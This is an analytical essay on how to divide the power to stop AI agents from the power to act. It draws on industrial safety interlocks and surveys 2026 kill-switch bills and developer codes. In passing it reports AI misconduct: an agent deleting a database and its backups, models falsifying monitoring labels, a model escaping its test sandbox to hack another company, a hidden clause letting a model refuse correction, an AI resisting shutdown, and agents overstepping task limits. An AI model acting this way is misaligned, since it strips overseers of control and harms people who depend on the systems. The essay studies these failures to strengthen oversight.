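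A shortage of time is a good reason to defer to automation only if the danger sets the deadline. If people have no time to step in because the AI acts so quickly, that is a reason to slow it down so they can supervise it. For example, a coding agent destroyed a company's database in nine seconds, too fast for a human to veto, but the deletion didn't need to happen that quickly. The company could have made every permanent deletion wait an hour.

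The hardest case is an urgent danger combined with an AI of unknown reliability. It may be possible to separate the urgent part of the work from the rest. In a chemical reactor, a simple temperature trip could shut off the heat within a second, while an AI's proposals to change the recipe waited for a chemist. ISO/IEC's control measures include a similar arrangement, in which a supervision function keeps an AI system within safe limits. Where the urgent part needs the AI's full judgment, as it might in missile defense, people have to choose between two unproven safeguards. It might be better to avoid the situation, for example by moving friendly aircraft out of the area, than to decide in advance which safeguard to trust.

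### When the AI raises the alarm

AI agents also refuse tasks and warn of danger, although so far we have mostly discussed an AI that is trying to go ahead. Suppose an AI at a waterworks declines to restart a pump because the seal may be leaking, and a supervisor who is behind schedule orders it to restart the pump anyway. Like the operators in the old accidents, the supervisor is overriding a protective act because it seems unnecessary.

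General distrust of AI is a weak reason to override such a refusal. Suppose 1% of restarts are dangerous, and the AI refuses 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. A refused restart then has about a 15% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose half of the AI's refusals have nothing to do with danger, because the AI is faulty or has some purpose of its own. The chance of danger is still about 8%, far above the 0.1% threshold in the earlier example. The supervisor should leave the pump off and send someone to look at the seal.

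Unlike an interlock, which can call only for the action its designers built in, an AI can call for anything, and may ask people to do something dangerous to avoid a danger that doesn't exist. Suppose an agent warns that an attacker has taken over the program that monitors it, and asks the security team to switch the program off. The team can safely pause the agent's work and inspect the monitor from another computer. Switching the monitor off would remove a safeguard because the system it monitors asked for that, so the team should treat the request like any other risky proposal from the agent.

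Anthropic has published case studies in which leading models from several developers falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. An AI that coaches a whistleblower may have noticed a real crime or misread an ordinary dispute. Either way, its warning is a reason to investigate, but not enough reason by itself to act on its recommendations.

A refusal can also keep a system running, as when an AI refuses to be shut down. And if an AI that controls a hospital's ventilation stops work because it suspects fraud in the billing department, its refusal endangers patients and protects nobody. As with the cooling water and the aircraft, whether a refusal is safe depends on the state in which it leaves the system.

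An AI can also refuse without telling anyone. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model accept correction from people even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause allowing a model to decline changes it found abhorrent. The experiment then failed, and Lundqvist found the clause only after asking why. This is one user's anecdote, and Claude may have copied a familiar idea by mistake. But a hidden refusal deserves none of the deference owed to an open alarm, because a supervisor can't examine it and decide whether to accept it, as they could with an open refusal.

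### Can an AI earn more autonomy?

People give a trainee more freedom as the trainee proves reliable, and it seems natural to do the same with AI, as research on obedient robots has recommended. An AI that never gained freedom would waste a lot of its supervisors' time, and they would probably stop paying attention anyway.

The case for deferring to automation is strongest for tasks where someone can check the result. Chen and colleagues consider their own project comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, not a fallible person, determines whether a fix has worked. They contrast this with research that is hard to supervise, where people could miss an AI's mistakes because they don't know the right answer either. By the same reasoning, a company might let an agent match invoices to deliveries long before letting it choose suppliers.

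Evidence may accumulate more slowly than people expect. An agent that makes ten risky decisions a day needs 300 days to reach the 3,000 failure-free decisions that would suggest a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the company replaces the underlying model every four months, no version will reach that number. HSE requires plant operators who modify a protective system to verify that the protection still works, and expects evidence about a control system to come from similar applications. A new model doing a new job may satisfy neither, even if it has the same name as the old one.

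It may also be impossible to get the right evidence. *Returning to ARC* points out that even optimists about monitoring typically expect it to break down at some point, when people can't recognize malicious behavior even after someone points it out. Nobody knows when this will happen. The essay considers it plausible that the main methods will all fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, since they tend to fail for the same reasons. If so, confidence based on using several methods could be badly misplaced, as it would be with two safety valves exposed to the same corrosion.

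That argument concerns AI considerably more capable than its supervisors, so it doesn't apply to an agent that sorts invoices. Researchers may also find better evidence than a record of good behavior. Lindsey's team is trying to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If such methods worked well enough, engineers could judge an AI partly from how it came to behave as it does, much as they now judge a valve from what they know about its parts. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) still calls it enormously challenging to measure whether alignment research has succeeded.

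A company can let an AI act without asking once it has good evidence that the AI's actions are usually harmless and that people can repair the damage when they aren't. Taking away people's power to stop the AI is a different decision. To justify it, the company would need to know that its staff's vetoes do more harm than they could prevent, including harm from dangers that no test has revealed. If an agent has paid 30,000 invoices correctly, it may be reasonable to let it pay the next one without approval, but that record provides very little evidence about what would happen if nobody could stop it.

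## Which remedies adopted after interlock accidents suit AI, and which must be turned round?

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued three versions of one instruction to reactor owners in three weeks. The first, *IE Bulletin No. 79-05* (1979), told them to make sure operators did not override automatic safety features "without sufficient cause". That wording would hardly have restrained the operators who cut back the cooling water, since they thought they had sufficient cause. Four days later, *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) removed the exception. *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979), issued on 21 April, restored a narrower one, which allows an override only if leaving the safety feature on would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the reactor vessel.

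A company could easily copy the wrong part of this remedy and tell staff not to override the automatic system, which would forbid them to veto anything an agent did. The NRC was protecting a safety action, but most of what an agent does is ordinary work. A rule that nobody acting alone may remove a protection would support the veto, because the veto is one of the protections.

### Who may cancel a stop

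The NRC's final version relied more on measurements than on the operators' judgment. Once low pressure had started the emergency pumps, operators could turn them off in only two situations. Either the plant's two low-pressure pumps were each delivering over 1,000 gallons a minute and conditions had been stable for 20 minutes, or the emergency pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Neither test used the water level, which had misled the operators at Three Mile Island. Those operators cut the flow within minutes, so they would have met neither condition.

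In the same bulletin, the NRC told owners to train operators to shut the reactor down promptly by hand after certain faults, such as a loss of feedwater. The NRC made protection harder to cancel and encouraged operators to start it sooner.

The IAEA's guidance on reactor control systems has the same asymmetry. Operators must be able to start the safety systems by hand. Automatic protection should "latch", which means that once started, it runs to completion even if the reading that triggered it returns to normal, and the equipment goes back to normal only when an operator deliberately resets it.

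Latching would suit AI agents well. The program that controlled access to Summer Yue's mailbox could have held the stop until she cleared it, so the stop would not have relied on her agent's working memory. Running the stop to completion would mean also stopping any other agents and scheduled jobs that the agent had started.

The IAEA also requires the protection system to be able to override unsafe actions by the ordinary control system. A veto should likewise take priority over an agent's ordinary work. A separate program that blocks the agent's dangerous commands is also a protection, and a user acting alone and in a hurry shouldn't be able to cancel all its blocks.

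There still has to be a way to cancel a protection that is doing harm. At the Mythic Society, an automatic check reportedly blocked the agent's attempts to stop its own runaway deletion. The NRC's exception would cover a case like that, but a person should decide whether it applies. Otherwise, an agent could cancel the veto whenever it judged stopping unsafe.

### Pilots, controllers and collision warnings

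The rule adopted for aircraft after Überlingen gives the machine more authority. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, requires pilots to follow a collision-avoidance advisory even if it contradicts the controller's instruction, and forbids them ever to maneuver in the direction opposite to the advisory. After a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict.

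The aviation rule, if copied literally, would tell staff to carry out an AI's proposal over their supervisor's objection. The rule makes sense for aircraft because the devices on the two aircraft coordinate their advice, so a crew that departs from it may fly into the path of one that is following it. The device also has one narrow job, and the controller gets authority back afterwards.

Even here, pilots keep some discretion. They may refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and the CAA's *SERA.3201 General* leaves the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action will best avoid a collision. Crews can interpret exceptions like these too broadly. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, warned that some crews might think their manuals allowed them to disregard an advisory because they could see the other aircraft. A sighting can be misleading, especially at night, and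 the aircraft they see may not be the one that caused the advisory.

The remedy could suit a few automatic devices that work alongside an AI. Suppose an AI plans the routes of driverless trucks in a freight yard, and each truck has a simple sensor that brakes before a collision. If a dispatcher orders a truck to reverse and the sensor brakes it, the sensor should override the order. That gives the AI no authority over the dispatcher. If the dispatcher orders a truck to stop, neither the sensor nor the AI should be able to move it.

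### Switches out of the driver's reach

British trains have a system called TPWS that applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, estimates in *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) that TPWS removed about 85% of the risk from trains passing red signals on main lines. Nobody has died in such an incident on those lines since the regulations requiring TPWS came into force.

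Train drivers sometimes have to pass a red signal, for instance because it is faulty. According to the *AWS and TPWS Handbook* (2015) from RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, a driver with the proper authority can press a button that overrides the automatic stop for about 20 seconds, or 60 on slower freight trains. The protection then comes back by itself. The switches that disable it for longer cannot be reached from the driving position.

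The railway still has trouble with "reset and go", ORR's term for when a driver resets the system after it has braked the train and continues without the signaller's authority. Some drivers may not know why the train stopped, because one red light on the standard control panel covers several causes. Newer panels have separate lights and a recorded voice that tells the driver to contact the signaller. In simulator tests for RSSB's *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS* (2007), a prototype control unit raised the share of correct diagnoses from 65% to 92%.

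A clearer message could also help when a program blocks an agent. A user who sees only "action failed" may tell the agent to try again, whereas "blocked: this would delete the only backup" gives the user a reason to stop and ask someone.

Involving a second person in an override does not always provide an independent check. In March 2015, a steam locomotive's warning system triggered a brake demand near Wootton Bassett in England. The rules required the driver to stop and contact the signaller. Instead, the driver told the fireman to open a valve that bypassed the demand, as Rail Technology Magazine's *Wootton Bassett SPAD occurred after driver bypassed brake demand* (2016) reports. According to the investigators' *Web site update and supplementary information*, opening the valve could also make later brake demands ineffective. The train later passed a red signal, although nobody was hurt.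 The fireman was following the driver's orders. A signaller would have been a better check because signallers have a separate view of the line and no train to keep on time.

An AI agent is often in the train driver's position, so it should not have permission to change its own approval settings, erase its logs or disable the stop control. The user should also need someone else's agreement before turning off protections on systems that other people depend on. But if a company treated the agent as the train protection system, users would need authorization to stop the agent, which would reverse the rule's purpose.

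### A permit for turning approval off

A bypass is an override that people arrange in advance, usually to test or repair equipment. IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants such as refineries, requires other measures to keep the plant safe during a bypass, with limits on duration, for example (Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes the clauses). The trade website Instrumentation Tools says a plant may keep running with a device in bypass only after a hazard analysis. It recommends review and approval beforehand, a record of active bypasses, and audits.

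American offshore platforms have more detailed rules. Under the eCFR's *§ 250.869 General platform operations*, operators may bypass safety devices only for startup, maintenance or testing, and must bypass as few as possible. Someone has to monitor whatever the device was protecting, from a place where they can still shut it down. Operators can't bypass the manual emergency shutdown for startup without the regulator's approval.

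These rules would adapt well to an agent that normally needs approval. Suppose a company wants an agent to reorganize 50,000 files overnight without asking about each one. A permit might let it move files but not delete them until 6 a.m., when the approval requirement would return. Someone outside the project would sign the permit, and an employee on call could cut off the agent's access. The stop would stay enabled, like the platform's emergency shutdown.

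A time limit alone would be too weak. In 2025 the US offshore regulator found that an operator allowed some bypasses to last 12 hours after only a conversation between the control room and the platform's manager. The agent at PocketOS needed only nine seconds to delete the database and its backups. A permit for an agent should also limit how many files it can change, or how much money it can spend, before approval is required again.

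The same inspections, of five platforms run by five operators, show how permits fail. BSEE (2025) found that several operators had policies for recording bypasses but staff weren't keeping adequate records. Some operators used a setting that disabled both high-pressure and low-pressure protection during startup, though they may have needed to bypass only the low-pressure protection. A user makes the same mistake by turning off every approval request because the ones about reading files are annoying.

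On one platform, the whole safety system was off while oil or gas was flowing. A project team had changed the control logic for construction work and never changed it back. The platform was one of only five chosen for a risk-based inspection, so the finding doesn't show how common this is. A software team could make a similar mistake by leaving an agent's test permissions in place after launch.

The IAEA recommends designs that prevent this kind of lapse. The control room should show which protections are out of service, and the display should be automatic if this happens often. If the conditions for an operational bypass no longer hold, the system should remove the bypass, move the plant to a condition where the bypass is allowed, or start the protection. An agent's permit could likewise end as soon as someone changes the agent's model, its instructions or the accounts it can use.

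Unlike a pressure sensor, an agent can also argue for its own bypass. If it writes a persuasive request to work without approval, the people signing the permit need to check its reasons against evidence the agent didn't write.

### Testing the stop

HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls for periodic tests to reveal hidden faults, even for low-integrity protection. The IAEA recommends testing everything from the sensor to the equipment that carries out the protective action, under real or simulated operating conditions where possible.

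British trains test their Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) equipment whenever a driver opens the cab. On trains with the newer control panel, the brakes stay on until the test succeeds. An AI agent could start work the same way. A separate program would give it a harmless task, stop it partway, and grant access to the company's accounts only if everything had halted.

This test should check whether the program can cut off the agent, not whether the agent agrees to stop, because a capable agent might recognize the test. If the stop works by withdrawing the agent's passwords, the result depends much less on the agent's cooperation.

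The test should also match the conditions of real use. Yue's instructions had worked on a small practice inbox. A realistic test would have used a very full one and sent the stop order from a phone, as Yue would have to do. The company should repeat the test on a schedule and after any change to the agent.

The people who hold the veto need practice too. Before a reactor's designers can rely on manual action alone, the IAEA wants them to show that operators will have clear information, written procedures, training and enough time. For new reactors, it advises a design that needs no operator action in the first 30 minutes of a serious accident. Very few AI agents act slowly enough to allow their supervisors that long. If a drill shows that staff need two minutes to recognize and block a bad transfer, the company can't count their veto as protection against transfers that finish in ten seconds.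 It has to delay the transfers or use an automatic check.

A drill should also continue after the stop. Railway signals normally stop trains when they fail, which is safe at first. Staff then get the trains moving again under special procedures, which ORR considers inherently less reliable because they depend on people communicating well and following the process. A hospital that switched off its scheduling AI would be in a similar position once nurses began assigning beds by phone.

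### Instruments that don't depend on the agent

After Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee recommended giving operators a continuous display of how close the cooling water was to boiling. The IAEA now advises measuring plant conditions directly wherever practicable, instead of inferring them. On new American offshore installations, federal rules in the eCFR bar control and safety devices from sharing sensing points, so a blocked pipe is less likely to give both a false reading.

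A separate program is not an independent check on an agent if it gets its information from the agent. Modern train protection has a similar weakness. It calculates when to brake from data that includes the train's braking ability, and ORR warns that it can't supervise the train safely if staff enter too high a value. A program that requires human approval for payments above $1,000 has the same weakness if it takes the amount from the agent's description. It should read the amount from the payment order that will go to the bank.

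### Nuisance trips

A nuisance trip is a false stop that happens often enough to annoy people. On the platforms that BSEE inspected, operators said they left some devices in bypass for long periods partly because waves and weather caused nuisance trips and alarms. These devices included emergency shutdown devices at the boat landing.

Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days in 2013. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and 89% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found that nurses at a children's hospital responded more slowly when they had recently had more alarms that needed no action. Some of those nurses may have been busier, so the alarms might not explain all of the delay.

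Requests for approval can have the same effect, as the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers suggests. If a rule forbids people to turn the requests off, they might just click "yes" without reading.

Sometimes the best solution is to change the behavior that triggers the alarm. A collision-avoidance device may give an advisory when an aircraft climbs quickly toward its assigned level, because the device can't detect that the pilot is about to level off. The CAA's *GM7 SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* tells pilots to climb or descend at less than 1,500 feet a minute over the last 1,000 feet if they know another aircraft is near the next level. This prevents false advisories without making the device less sensitive. Similarly, a coding agent could work on a copy of the company's files and ask for approval once, before it changes the originals.

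Where that isn't possible, someone has to decide which stops to give up. In a trial that Deborah Whalen and colleagues described in 2014, a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center cut its audible alarms by 89% and reported no harm from missed events. One ward is too small to rule out rare harm, but the result suggests that most of the alarms had done little good.

For an agent, the same trade-off depends on how tired the supervisor is. Suppose a supervisor who gets 200 requests a day catches 5% of the dangerous ones, but would catch 17% with only 20 requests. If a separate program picks 20 requests that include 70% of the dangerous ones, the supervisor catches 17% of that 70%, or about 12% of all the dangerous requests, instead of 5%. The program would be worth using if it picked out at least 30% of the dangerous requests.

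But a careful supervisor who catches 60% of dangerous actions however many requests there are would catch only 42% after the change, because 30% of the dangerous actions would never reach a person. The company could have the supervisor review two of the 180 unselected actions each day, but if one in 1,000 of those were dangerous, it would take about 500 days on average to find one. So the agent still needs limits that don't depend on anyone noticing a dangerous action, such as having no permission to delete backups. The agent also must not choose which of its actions a person sees.

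### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Purpose | For AI | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators may not cancel automatic protection | Keep a protective act going until it is safe to end it | Reverses if copied literally | Protect stops placed on the agent, not the agent's own actions |
| Operators can start protection by hand | Catch dangers that the automation misses | Transfers | People can veto the agent without its consent |
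| Protection stays on until someone resets it | Prevent an accidental restart | Transfers | A program outside the agent holds the stop |
| Pilots follow the collision warning over the controller | Keep two crews to one coordinated plan | Reverses for a general agent | Give priority only to narrow, well-tested protective devices |
| Drivers need authority to disable train protection | Keep someone under pressure from removing it alone | Transfers, with the agent in the driver's place | Neither the agent nor a hurried user can turn off shared protections |
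| Bypass permits | Make gaps in protection short, visible and deliberate | Needs conditions | Limit actions as well as hours, and have an independent person sign |
| Regular tests of the protection | Find hidden faults before an emergency | Needs conditions | Test the cut-off rather than the agent's obedience, and repeat after changes |
| Drills | Show whether people can act in time | Transfers | Include working without the AI and restarting it |
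| Separate instruments | Keep one fault from misleading both control and protection | Transfers | Check the real payment or file, not the agent's description |
| Fewer nuisance trips | Keep people attentive and protections switched on | Needs conditions | Let a separate program choose the requests, and sample what it leaves out |

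## How do current laws and developers' rules divide the power to stop from the power to act?

After Three Mile Island, reactor operators could start emergency cooling whenever they thought it necessary, but had to meet strict conditions before turning it off. The rules that governments and developers are now writing for AI also tend to make protective steps easier to take than risky ones. A single company or official can usually stop a model, while some of the model's riskier actions need a person's approval. Few of the rules specify who should bear the losses from a mistaken stop.

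### A stop that has already happened

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), reports that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone within hours.

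The two sides disagree about whether the stop was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which rival models shared and the government had known about before the release.

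The government lifted the order after several weeks. CEPA, a think tank that studies European and American policy, argues that the order hurt people who used the models to defend computer systems. The order was a false stop if Anthropic's account is right, or a justified stop that still did some harm if the government's is right.

Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on export controls, which let it impose a license requirement by letter, immediately and without public consultation. Nobody had used these controls to restrict access to an AI model before. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asks who should be able to restrict access in this way and on what evidence, and calls export control the least accountable tool the government had.

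Critics also suspect favoritism. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. The defense secretary, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. That doesn't prove a political motive, but without a published standard, a company has no good way to test its suspicion. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

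### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government a dedicated power of this kind. Shortly before, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill was still a proposal in November, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends on 3 January 2027.

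The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down.

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the work to a backup, but it would not have to require any of these measures. A hospital's AI supplier could therefore have a well-tested off switch while the hospital had no plan for working without the AI.

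The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended behavior that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage would qualify. Several kinds of behavior would also qualify even if they hurt nobody, such as interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding something from a monitor or pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Read literally, the unintended-goal category could include fairly trivial mistakes. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

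The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The company could also shut down its own model at any time, so either party could stop the model alone, which is one-out-of-two voting. The bill does not require anyone's approval before a company releases a model.

Under the bill, the government could issue an order only after an incident, and behavior during structured testing doesn't count as one. This should prevent some false stops, but the government might have to wait for a dangerous model to misbehave in the real world. The bill's sponsors name the June dispute as one of the two problems it addresses (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Yet the bill probably wouldn't have authorized the June order, because that dispute was about what a tester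 had made a model do. The rules on milder measures might apply earlier, when there is credible evidence of a risk.

The reporting deadline is another weakness. A company would have 15 days to tell the department about an incident, so the Secretary might not know to use the emergency power until two weeks into an emergency.

### California's proposals

In 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have made developers build the means to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom revived the idea two years later because of alarm over AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems.

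In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked a state agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including a kill switch that independent organizations would keep testing. The order itself did not give anyone the power to stop a model.

The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. Developers would need verified plans for containing a dangerous model and shutting it down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. This cap would limit what developers may do in the first place, and the federal bill contains no such limit.

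The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. Giving the company the first chance to act makes sense because its engineers know which servers to switch off and which customers depend on them. But officials would have to learn of the danger, contact the company and wait for a refusal before they could use the power. The recommendations would help officials learn of the danger sooner by shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

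The agency also suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation organization METR, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. An auditor who depends on a company for future work may hesitate to report that the company's kill switch failed a test.

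None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue "real shutdown authority".

### Stopping before a court decides

A government that can shut down a model immediately will sometimes do so before a judge has seen the evidence. Under the federal bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and the request would count as refused if no answer came. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait a week for a decision. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, and the order has no expiry date.

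Requiring a full hearing first would be a mistake. A model that is attacking a power grid could do most of its damage before the hearing began. But the objection to acting first grows stronger the longer an order lasts, because officials should be learning more about whether the danger is real.

Suppose a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm each day it ran, and a needless shutdown would do 10. By the earlier formula, officials should stop the model if the chance of danger is above about 1%. On the first evening they estimate the chance at 5%, so they order a shutdown. By the next afternoon, engineers have found an innocent explanation for most of the evidence, and the officials' estimate has fallen to 0.5%. The order was reasonable when they made it, but they should now lift it.

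An order that expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it would deal with much of this objection. American temporary restraining orders already work similarly. In federal court, an order issued without notice to the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the court extends it or the other side agrees to extend it. A private party that asks for such an order must also normally put up money to compensate the other side if the order proves wrongful, although the federal government is exempt.

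### One person to stop, two to act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the staff who oversee a high-risk system the power to veto its output and to stop it, without waiting for an incident or a minister's order. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not reduce it much.

The European Commission can ask developers to restrict or withdraw the general-purpose models on which many of these systems run. But someone at an airport who sees a face-recognition system making mistakes can stop using it without involving the Commission.

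The Act also makes it harder to act on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match the system reports until at least two people with suitable training and authority have separately confirmed it, so either reviewer can block the action alone.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, like the person in the worked example. If they judge independently, both accept only 4% of the false matches, while at least one rejects almost 10% of the correct ones. The second reviewer greatly reduces the number of innocent people who are stopped, but nearly doubles the number of correct matches that nobody acts on. The benefit would be much smaller if both reviewers judged from the same blurred photograph.

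The rule has a large exception for police, border, immigration and asylum authorities, which need not follow it where doing so would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Their mistakes could be among the most harmful to the person identified.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

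### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave and is used in training them. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down an AI system. Claude may object, suggest an alternative or refuse to take part in a task it considers wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or copy itself elsewhere to get its way.

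Claude can refuse to act but should not refuse to stop. The person and the model can each veto an action, and neither can override the other's veto. This resembles the rule that either party can trigger protection alone, although a refusal can do harm when other people depend on the work. Claude's constitution acknowledges this risk and warns against excessive caution.

Under the constitution, if Claude has strong evidence that it has been stolen, it should stop helping the thief but still not resist being shut down or retrained. A thief could therefore turn the model off but, if Claude's original training worked, could not put it to use. That seems the right priority, because a model that resisted anyone it believed to be a thief might resist its rightful operators by mistake.

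Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and if it can't finish a task within the rules, it should let the task fail. Under this code, the agent that couldn't upload a report to the company's drive should have told the user so instead of trying to publish it on a public website.

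Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train a model, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even a final code would only state what the company wants. Lindsey remarked that alignment training often generalizes poorly, so a model might not follow such a code in every situation.

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a safeguard that depends less on the model's cooperation. He argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task, as reported in The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Companies protect their bank accounts from insiders by limiting what each person can reach and keeping the ability to withdraw that access, rather than by asking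 everyone to be honest.

One product already works roughly this way. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

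### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who can stop the AI | Whose agreement is needed before it acts | Who bears the cost of a mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce order, June 2026 | The Commerce Department | A license for access by foreign nationals | Anthropic and its customers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The developer at any time, or the Secretary after an incident | Nobody's | The developer and its customers |
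| California recommendations (proposed) | The developer, or the state if the developer refuses | Independent testers would check models, and the state could cap AI that designs AI | The developer and its customers, unless legislators add compensation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The staff overseeing the system | Two people's, for most biometric identification | The organization using the system |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic and others with legitimate authority | Claude may decline the task | The user |
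| Microsoft's draft code | An authorized person | The model must stay within the rules | The user, whose task may fail |

The two developers' documents favor stopping most strongly, which is reasonable because most of the stops they cover are small. For example, a user whose report fails to upload can try again. But a government order can take a model away from everyone who uses it, so the federal bill guards against false stops by requiring an incident and a proportionate response. The bill does, however, make an order hard to cancel once the Secretary has issued it.

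### What an order can reach

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would use it but vague about when its use would be justified, because so many kinds of behavior count as an incident.

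The second question may be the hardest to answer in law. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that whoever controls the means of stopping an AI may not be its developer or owner. The company that runs a model can easily block a criminal's account. But if an agent has escaped and is running on rented computers in three countries, officials might need help from cloud companies and network operators. They would have to find where it was running, choose the least disruptive step that would stop it, and check that the step had worked.

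The federal bill's orders apply only to companies above its size thresholds. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own machines, an order to the original developer won't turn off that copy.

An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), dismisses the kill switch as bad policy inspired by science fiction. It describes a hypothetical AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. Such an attack may be unlikely, but recent break-ins by AI agents make it harder to dismiss as fiction. The example is more useful as a warning that a switch relying on the same passwords as the AI might fail when people need it.

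### Reasons not to press the switch

Some lawmakers, including Republican Senator John Kennedy, want to require a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

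Paul feared that such a broad requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyze prescriptions. Kennedy rejected Paul's offer of a committee to study the risks, saying it could cause more delay. Paul's concern about breadth is reasonable, but lawmakers could address much of it by setting a size threshold, as the House bill does.

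A company that alone controls the off switch may use it too rarely. Suppose a needless shutdown would cost the company $10 million, while leaving a dangerous model running would do $1 billion of damage. Counting everyone's losses, the company should stop the model if the chance of danger is above about 1%. But if the company expects to pay for only $50 million of that damage, stopping the model is in its own interest only above about 17%. Between those figures, the company would gain by keeping the model running, at other people's expense.

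Mark Beall, president of an advocacy group that supports the House bill, argues that companies able to control their agents will win customers and enter riskier markets. That may well give companies a reason to install an off switch, but it gives them less reason to use it, since customers dislike losing a service they depend on.

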